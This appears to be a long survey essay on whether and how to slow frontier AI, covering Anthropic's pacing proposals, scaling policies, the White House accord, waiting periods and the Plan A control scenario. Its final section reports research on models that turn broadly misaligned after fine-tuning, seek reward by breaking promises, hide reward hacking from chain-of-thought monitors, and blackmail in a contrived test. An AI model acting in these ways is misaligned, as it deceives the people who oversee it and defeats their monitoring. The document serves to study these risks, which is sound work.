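A possible example of one lab imitating another came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators. Altman called this "a great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would do it too, as the blogger Manton Reece recorded in his post *Pacing the Frontier*. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, so OpenAI had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny.

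The other half of the argument is that building at the frontier gives a company influence on governments. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to be more open about safety. He also says that policymakers grew more willing to act after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. A company without such a model could only have predicted these risks. The episode supports the influence argument, but it also shows a drawback, since Anthropic got this evidence by building a system with the dangerous ability.

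### The older plan to win

Amodei describes the race to the top as a strategy in which Anthropic is meant to demonstrate that a company can work responsibly, so that market pressure pushes the others to do the same. He denies that it means good people should reach superintelligence before bad people do, which is how critics often read it.

The plan he is disowning is older than Anthropic. A careful project would get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, then use its lead for safety, either by taking its time over the last and most dangerous steps or by using its AI to stop everyone else's. Yudkowsky's institute, which now campaigns for a halt, hoped in its early years to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone built an unfriendly one. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a national version, in which the United States would build a healthy lead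 over China and use part of it to work on alignment.

The older plan fails if the careful project comes second, but the race to the top could still succeed as long as the winner had copied enough of the careful company's methods. The race to the top also gives the company a reason to publish its safety techniques, which a project trying to win outright might prefer to keep to itself.

Anthropic has not entirely abandoned the older plan. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's September essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This is Aschenbrenner's reasoning, in which a lead provides time to work on safety. Amodei wants American rivals to match Anthropic's safety practices, but he wants China to stay behind. After the White House's autumn accord on superintelligence, Anthropic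 commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the remark in a list of criticisms of the company, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

### Two races at once

Amodei admits that although his "race to the top" strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise the others' standards, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic had recognized this problem by 2023, when it wrote that it must avoid letting safety-motivated research accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It didn't usually publish research that made models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and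 began to deploy it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races. They copy its safety practices, but they also try to match its progress toward superintelligence. That might be worth it if the "top" were high enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate, so a race that brought every company up to those standards would leave all the companies in danger, and sooner. He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can race to the top from second place. He likes the recruiting example, but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they came for X because they think it is the right thing to say, which would mislead other companies about how much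 X matters.

Amodei had already answered the point about second place in a footnote to the November essay, where he says the race to the top works from behind, but less powerfully. He had put this more strongly in October, in a long reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. He also listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or time in the past year, such as delaying its Mythos model, putting strong biological safeguards on its models, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices led to real losses, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

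This reply explains why Anthropic wants to lead, but it doesn't settle whether leading is worth it. Amodei would need to show that the influence a company gains by moving from second place to first reduces the danger by more than the extra speed increases it. He has given examples of the influence and conceded that there is extra speed, but he hasn't estimated either effect. Mowshowitz hasn't either, but his objection depends less on their sizes, because if the leader's standards are too low, it isn't enough for other companies to copy them perfectly.

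### Benefit: the cost of not building

Amodei was a biologist before he moved into AI in 2014, because he thought it would eventually be the best way to find treatments for major diseases. He believes AI could cure most of them in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, a ten-year halt would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented, even if every country kept the agreement perfectly. This makes it his most direct argument against a worldwide halt.

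The argument still depends on the size of the risk. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90% likely will expect superintelligence to kill the patients along with everyone else, while someone who puts the risk at 1% may think waiting is more dangerous, at least for people who are already ill.

The political half of the argument is about who would have AI if democracies held back. Amodei expects powerful AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his June essay, he imagines 100 million of them, including 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He thinks a country just three years behind might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. So he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its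 members, denies them to adversaries and gradually draws in the rest of the world. He worries that neither governments nor companies, even in democracies, can safely have full control of AI, and he wants checks on both.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, then discusses China as if the same systems would stay under the control of the states that own them. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei does write in the passage Bauschard quotes that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. But his argument then depends on the American precautions working, since otherwise a democratic lead would only change which country loses control first.

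### Why Amodei rejects a stop, and when he would accept one

All four arguments also depend on the belief that careful people can build powerful AI safely. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he believed "deeply in our ability to prevail". He explained why in November. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on what people do, and he disagrees with those who imagine that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with fixed odds. Whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He concludes that the right choices can make the risks "very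 small", though never zero.

Few people on the other side would dispute that choices affect the risk, since a halt is itself a choice, but they dispute how far good choices by developers could reduce it. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view a belief in operational excellence combined with moderate caution, and says Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He doesn't believe that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research.

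In the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. The first reason would be much weaker if those states also halted. The third matters most, because if people can't build AI safely, the benefits would never arrive and it would hardly matter who built it. Amodei seems to accept this, since he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

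In 2023, Anthropic described three kinds of scenario for how hard it might be to align advanced AI. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system broadly more intelligent than people, so no one should build one. The company said that in a pessimistic scenario its job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If alignment were extremely hard but perhaps not impossible, it might instead support halting AI progress while the research continued. Anthropic's thinking therefore included a halt from the beginning, as something to call for once the evidence justified it.

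That evidence is hard to recognize. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Like MIRI, it thought that a model that passes even very hard tests may only be pretending to be aligned. MIRI therefore wants to halt frontier development, whereas Anthropic made what it called "a big, risky bet" on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to translate a network's internal calculations into steps that people can follow. Anthropic expected that telling an aligned model from a pretending one would be nearly impossible with other methods and "merely very difficult" with this one. It said developers should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until there was enough evidence to rule that out.

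Amodei hasn't said what result would persuade him that safe AI is impossible, and the decision would be Anthropic's own. In 2023 the company planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. Calvin criticizes the third version of the resulting policy, which he says abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

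## Slowing down without stopping

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known attempt at a conditional pause. The company published the first version in September 2023, six months after the open letter asked every lab to stop. Other labs soon copied the format, and for about two years it was the main alternative to both halting development and continuing at full speed.

### Conditional pauses

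A conditional pause is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing about the danger. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is thirty years away and someone who expects it in three years can still agree on which test results would be alarming and what a company should do if it gets them. The first person doesn't expect to give up anything by signing.

Holden Karnofsky made this case in *We're Not Ready* (2023). At the time, he worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and was married to Anthropic's president. He wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. Since it wasn't, he compared policies that companies and governments might actually adopt. He was unsure whether a partial pause would help, because it might hold back the more careful developers and end in a burst of fast progress. He thought conditional policies were a good compromise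 with people who were less worried than he was.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that if the world were united on minimizing catastrophic risk, a long, enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware would make it considerably safer. But the world was not united, and he expected good conditional policies to bring much of the benefit. So two of the most prominent supporters of conditional pauses disagreed with advocates of a halt mainly about what was politically possible.

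Critics thought the compromise would make a real stop less likely. Simeon Campos argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies skipped the first step of ordinary risk management, which is to state an acceptable level of risk and then show that the actual risk is lower. The name itself implied that scaling would continue. On this view, a company could point to its policy when regulators asked questions and keep training larger models.

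Anthropic's policy borrowed its structure from the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models in 2023 were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it raised the risk of catastrophic misuse substantially above the risk from textbooks and search engines, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic would test for this each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause.

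The policy did lead to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed level 3 protections, so it switched them on and released the model the same day. The outcome matched supporters' hope that the threat of a pause would push a company to prepare in time, and also critics' prediction that development would continue.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the pledge to halt. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the introduction, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk in place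 of the pledge. Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company would still delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the revision.

The critics were right that a company can rewrite its own promises, and Anthropic did so as the dangers were becoming more concrete. It's less clear that the pledge was just a cover. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping it is much like Karnofsky's reason in 2023 for doubting partial pauses, and it would not apply to a rule that bound every developer. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run, though no pledge required it to.

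### The White House Accord

The US government's response to the summer's incidents was also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title overstates the document's contents. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. He ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the day he signed the accord.

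The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
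- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or how soon a company may train the next one, so the accord would delay a model only if someone inside a company decided that a fault was serious enough to justify waiting.

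The accord creates no legal duties either. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

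### Waiting periods

Two months later Amodei outlined the federal law he would like to see next. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He wants the law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

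Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially. Today, a company's researchers can use a model as soon as it is finished to write code and run experiments for the next one. The company could still sell the model during the wait, because the rule restricts only its use in improving future frontier models.

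How much this slows a company down depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the company's researchers would work twice as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a 60-day wait, they use the old model to do work that would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 30 days. In general, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays them by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait delays them by about five days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and a much larger effect if each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears.

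The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect with a much more detailed model of AI progress. Lifland reports the delay to two milestones. The first is when AI matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is when it can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
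|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The waits delay the first milestone by roughly one waiting period and the second by nearly twice that. This fits the calculation above, in which each wait causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research.

These figures are medians from wide distributions, and they rest on favorable assumptions. For the longer period, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait. The 14-day estimates assume the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. They also give little indication of what happens if only one company waits, since a rival that doesn't could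 reach the milestones first.

So far only Anthropic has promised to wait, and for 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) noted that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and took this as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up with competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time. Lifland calls the trial "non-negligible" and likes the idea of practicing the technique, but he wants even the 60-to-90-day version to be longer.

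Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said the company had recently decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve both, especially the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced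 models.

Amodei calls a six-week delay in starting training "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing a company's position in the race, while the model estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A company that starts training six weeks late may lose customers to its rivals. But its researchers keep working during those weeks, and the training run can use whatever they discover, so the company makes up most of the lost time.

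Outsiders also have difficulty telling such a delay from normal scheduling. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post sharing the announcement on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake after such a public statement. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which could matter more than the delay if those researchers would otherwise have been speeding up the next model.

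### Limits on capability

Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, would bring back the conditional pause as law. Governments would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This would fix one weakness of Anthropic's old policy, because a company couldn't drop the rule when a competitor got close.

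OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

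An agreement like this needs a measure of ability that every lab accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. A lower number means better predictions. For a text of *n* words to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). One attraction is that labs can calculate it easily and without arguing over which tasks count as dangerous.

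Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Such practice can make a model much better at long projects without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

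Kaplan's objection applies to the measure used, not to the idea of agreed limits. Nobody can yet say how much delay such limits would cause, because that depends on where labs set them and what counts as adequate safeguards. A first limit well above the labs' current models might cause no delay for a year, while one just above them could stop progress altogether.

The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can apply the second test well. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block a dangerous model, since he trusts them more than he trusts companies to weigh the risks of their own products. But he expects any procedure to involve contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. To pace development, he prefers caps on the compute companies may use for AI research and development. A regulator can enforce a cap without deciding whether a particular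 model is safe, but the cap slows research by the same amount whether the models turn out to be dangerous or harmless.

### Plan A

Together, these measures would probably delay the most dangerous systems by months. The AI Futures Project thinks the world needs years, and in July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for how the world might get them. In the scenario, which the group calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, the US and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

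Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. In the late 2020s the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find almost all the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. New training runs stop while they negotiate.
2. Training resumes, with research in the open. Companies have to share their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but the plan advises against publishing the weights of frontier models.
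3. From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a common ceiling on capability, at the same rate and at the same time. The existing companies still train the models and sell them around the world.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the greatest human geniuses, and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment and on practical problems such as disease.
5. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

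The fourth step is the most dangerous because it means relying on billions of very capable systems before anyone knows that they are aligned. To manage this risk, the plan uses *control*, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it wants to. The systems would stay in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did and report anything suspicious to people, while other teams constantly tried to break the defenses. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so the plan keeps the ceiling below that level.

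Control doesn't resolve MIRI's objection that people can't check alignment research done by AI. Plan A would reduce that problem but not remove it, by giving researchers years instead of months and letting them throw away a bad result without a competitor overtaking them. Alexander still calls it a "bootstraps problem". The AIs' first task would be to help make their successors trustworthy enough to do alignment research without faking it.

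MIRI would rather not build genius-level AI until the science is ready. The AI Futures Project calls this approach Plan S and gives MIRI's draft treaty as an example. A co-author of the project's scenario wrote in the discussion under the announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Plan S is better if an agreement could last for many decades and more capable AI would add little to alignment research in its early years. If the agreement is likely to collapse within a decade or two, and stronger systems would be safe and useful under guard, it is better to use the time to build them carefully, as in Plan A. The AI Futures Project leans toward Plan A. It worries that a stop would end in another race, perhaps under worse political conditions and with a secret project already under way.

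Some readers thought Plan A gave up too much in return. One commenter wanted penalties for sharing new AI research, because an efficient enough learning algorithm might make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, where inspectors wouldn't find it. An author replied that restricting speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but said he was open to such restrictions if they had enough political support. Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of compute severely and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A instead tries to hold back algorithms while building more data centers, which creates an overhang if the deal fails. The scenario deals with this by putting China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where each country's rival could quickly threaten them, so that the owner would destroy its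 own chips rather than lose them.

The authors also disagree with MIRI about human enhancement. A commenter argued that alignment might be as far beyond today's researchers as a Moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks, and that a longer halt would give people time to make themselves more intelligent. One author replied that enhancement was only one of several ways the world might become better prepared, and he worried that enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster. But if alignment is that hard, Plan A's few years with genius-level AI may not be enough, and the case for Plan S becomes much stronger.

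The authors want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and they want research to stop sooner. Pausing it at once would send China a signal and save time that the deal depends on. The inspection technology the deal needs would take another year or two to get ready. If research continued at full speed in the meantime, much of the time the deal was supposed to save would be gone before it took effect. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would recover only a few months of that time.

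Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is almost exactly what the AI Futures Project proposes, in Plan A, to build in the mid-2030s and then study for years. But Amodei wants American companies to build it first, and Lifland notes that Amodei's November essay mentions international coordination only sparingly, although it was the third step of his September plan. Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in return for a slowdown that China also observed.

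That would take an American government willing to make the offer. The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would, including by cheating when it benefits them. In the autumn of 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although a summit with Xi Jinping had just made some progress and the two countries had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

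## Does alignment research need frontier models?

According to the access argument, some dangerous behaviors appear only in strong models. If a model can't stay on task for more than ten minutes, researchers can't use it to learn how a model would respond to an obstacle that lasts three days. They could theorize about such behavior in advance, but they couldn't test their theories, and they might spend years on a problem that never appears and overlook a real one.

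In a 2023 debate hosted by Ben West, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument from history. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they did theoretical work, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments in reinforcement learning. Belrose called this period the last "pause" and thought it had produced very little. By her account, MIRI had admitted that its theoretical research failed, and a program that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 2016 now looked mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She thought the period had also produced misleading ideas that MIRI still uses, including the analogy with evolution and the distinction between inner and outer alignment. She expected another pause to bring back the same conditions, in which plausible but false ideas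 would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

Belrose credits the era of large models with successes such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Paul Christiano and colleagues worked out that method's modern form in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, which are toy experiments by her standard. Researchers did need capable language models to see how useful the method was and where it fails. Alignment research also had few people and little money before 2020, so it's hard to tell how much of its poor record came from the lack of large models.

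Amodei makes much the same point about 2023 when he compares early alignment work to studying human psychology through bacteria. But he also calls today's models a gold mine, so his argument no longer gives a reason to build stronger ones immediately. To justify continued building, he would also need to argue either that researchers will soon have learned most of what they can from these models, or that their findings become outdated as designs change. The first looks doubtful, since in July 2026 researchers published an important new finding about o3, a model OpenAI had released fifteen months earlier. The second is more plausible, and recent work on models' written reasoning provides some evidence for it.

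### Six levels of access

"Access" can mean very different things, and most alignment research doesn't need all of them:

1. *Querying.* A researcher sends the model questions and reads its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning.
2. *Fine-tuning.* The researcher trains the model further on chosen examples and observes how it changes. Some companies sell this as a service without handing over the model.
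3. *Holding the weights.* With a copy of the model, the researcher can read its internal activity and alter it.
4. *Checkpoints.* These are copies that the developer saved at different points in training. Comparing them shows when a trait appeared.
5. *Training logs.* These record what the model did during training and how the developer's software scored it, which helps in tracing a trait to its cause.
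6. *Compute to repeat a run.* The researcher trains the model again with one thing changed. This is the most reliable test of a cause, and usually the most expensive.

How much of a model a researcher can examine is separate from how strong the model is. A paying customer of a leading company can query one of the strongest models but do little else with it. Someone who downloads Olmo 3, an open model with unusually thorough documentation, gets the weights and several checkpoints of a model well behind the frontier.

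Seeing inside a model can matter a great deal for monitoring it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared ways of catching a model that relies on a hint when it answers math problems and other questions. Some of the models reasoned in words, and others in internal states that nobody can read directly. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internals they could see than on whether the model reasoned in words.

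### Eight findings from 2025 and 2026

Jan Betley and colleagues made one of the best-known alignment discoveries of 2025 with fine-tuning alone. For *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some in favor of AI enslaving humans, while the original gave none. When the user in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the misalignment disappeared.

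OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o to the public, so the researchers didn't need a special arrangement. Edward Turner and colleagues later reproduced the effect in an open model small enough to run on a phone. In 2023, Belrose thought that developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well and that it was hard to imagine it being much more aligned. Two years later, GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4, still surprised the people studying it, which counts against that part of her argument.

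Other work studies the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer, called a *chain of thought*. People or other AI systems can read it for signs of misbehavior, but this helps only if the model can't choose what its reasoning shows. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, from March 2026, measured how well models can control their reasoning by having them solve problems under a rule, such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, called the low figure good news for monitoring. Researchers can run such tests by querying a model, provided the company shows the model's reasoning.

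By November the outlook for monitoring models' written reasoning was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Models could do more silent reasoning if their first stage of training had made them better at predicting text, or if their design had been changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

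In the March study, control over written reasoning had fallen with more reinforcement learning. Both results could be true of different kinds of training, but anyone who relied on the March result would have been reassured too soon. This somewhat supports the view that lessons go out of date. The November study required models from different designs and stages of training, which outsiders rarely have, though they can check parts of it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered evidence that better text prediction goes with more silent reasoning, and asked every frontier lab to publish the relationship for its own models.

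The finding about o3 came from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems from outside the labs, and OpenAI. A model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave alike for as long as the scoring rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way around. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

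gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards finishing) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty)

A late checkpoint of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. So the model followed the grader much more closely later in training. These checkpoints had received no safety training, and the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. The researchers didn't simply tell the model in a prompt what the grader wanted because they worried that a capable model would recognize the test. In an example they give, GPT-5.5 recognized it and wrote the code the user preferred.

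OpenAI had to supply the checkpoints. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The effect may require a stronger model or heavier training than Olmo's, which would support the access argument, or something about o3's training may have been unusual. One failed replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Developers worry about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In one small training run at Google, a penalty meant to discourage such shortcuts also fell, by accident, on the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks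 that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention hacking less.

The finding depended on Google's logs but not on a frontier system, since the run wasn't part of any production model. An outsider could deliberately set up the same mistake with an open model, but would first have to think of it.

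*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) also uses material from inside Google. It examines a version of Gemini trained to imitate sample answers but not trained with reinforcement learning. This version had three traits that other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. Deleting the sample answers that showed a trait worked surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. For blackmail and date confusion, the researchers found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. The trait seemed to pass from the model that wrote the answers to the model that learned from them, and the researchers still can't say which features of the answers carried it. This kind of work requires training data and enough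 compute to retrain a model repeatedly.

Only one of the eight findings clearly required a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, so it paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. This example fits the access argument, because researchers can't observe a model working for days until someone has built one that can.

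The eighth finding is mainly mathematical. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. A textbook equation from evolutionary biology illustrates this kind of reasoning. If a fraction *p* of a model's attempts show some trait, and those attempts score *d* points higher on average than the rest, the trait spreads at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. A trick that raises the score in one of ten kinds of task is reinforced in only a tenth of the training, whereas a habit of working out what the grader wants may be reinforced throughout.

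The framework similarly predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, including seeking reward. If this is right, one result of Højmark and colleagues' study may be quite general. Researchers can do the mathematics without access to any model, and can test it by running reinforcement learning on open models.

| Study | What it found | Access it needed | Newest model needed? | Lab's cooperation needed? |
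|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Training on insecure code makes a model misaligned more broadly | Fine-tuning | No | No |
| *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* | Models have little control over their written reasoning | Querying, with the reasoning visible | No | No |
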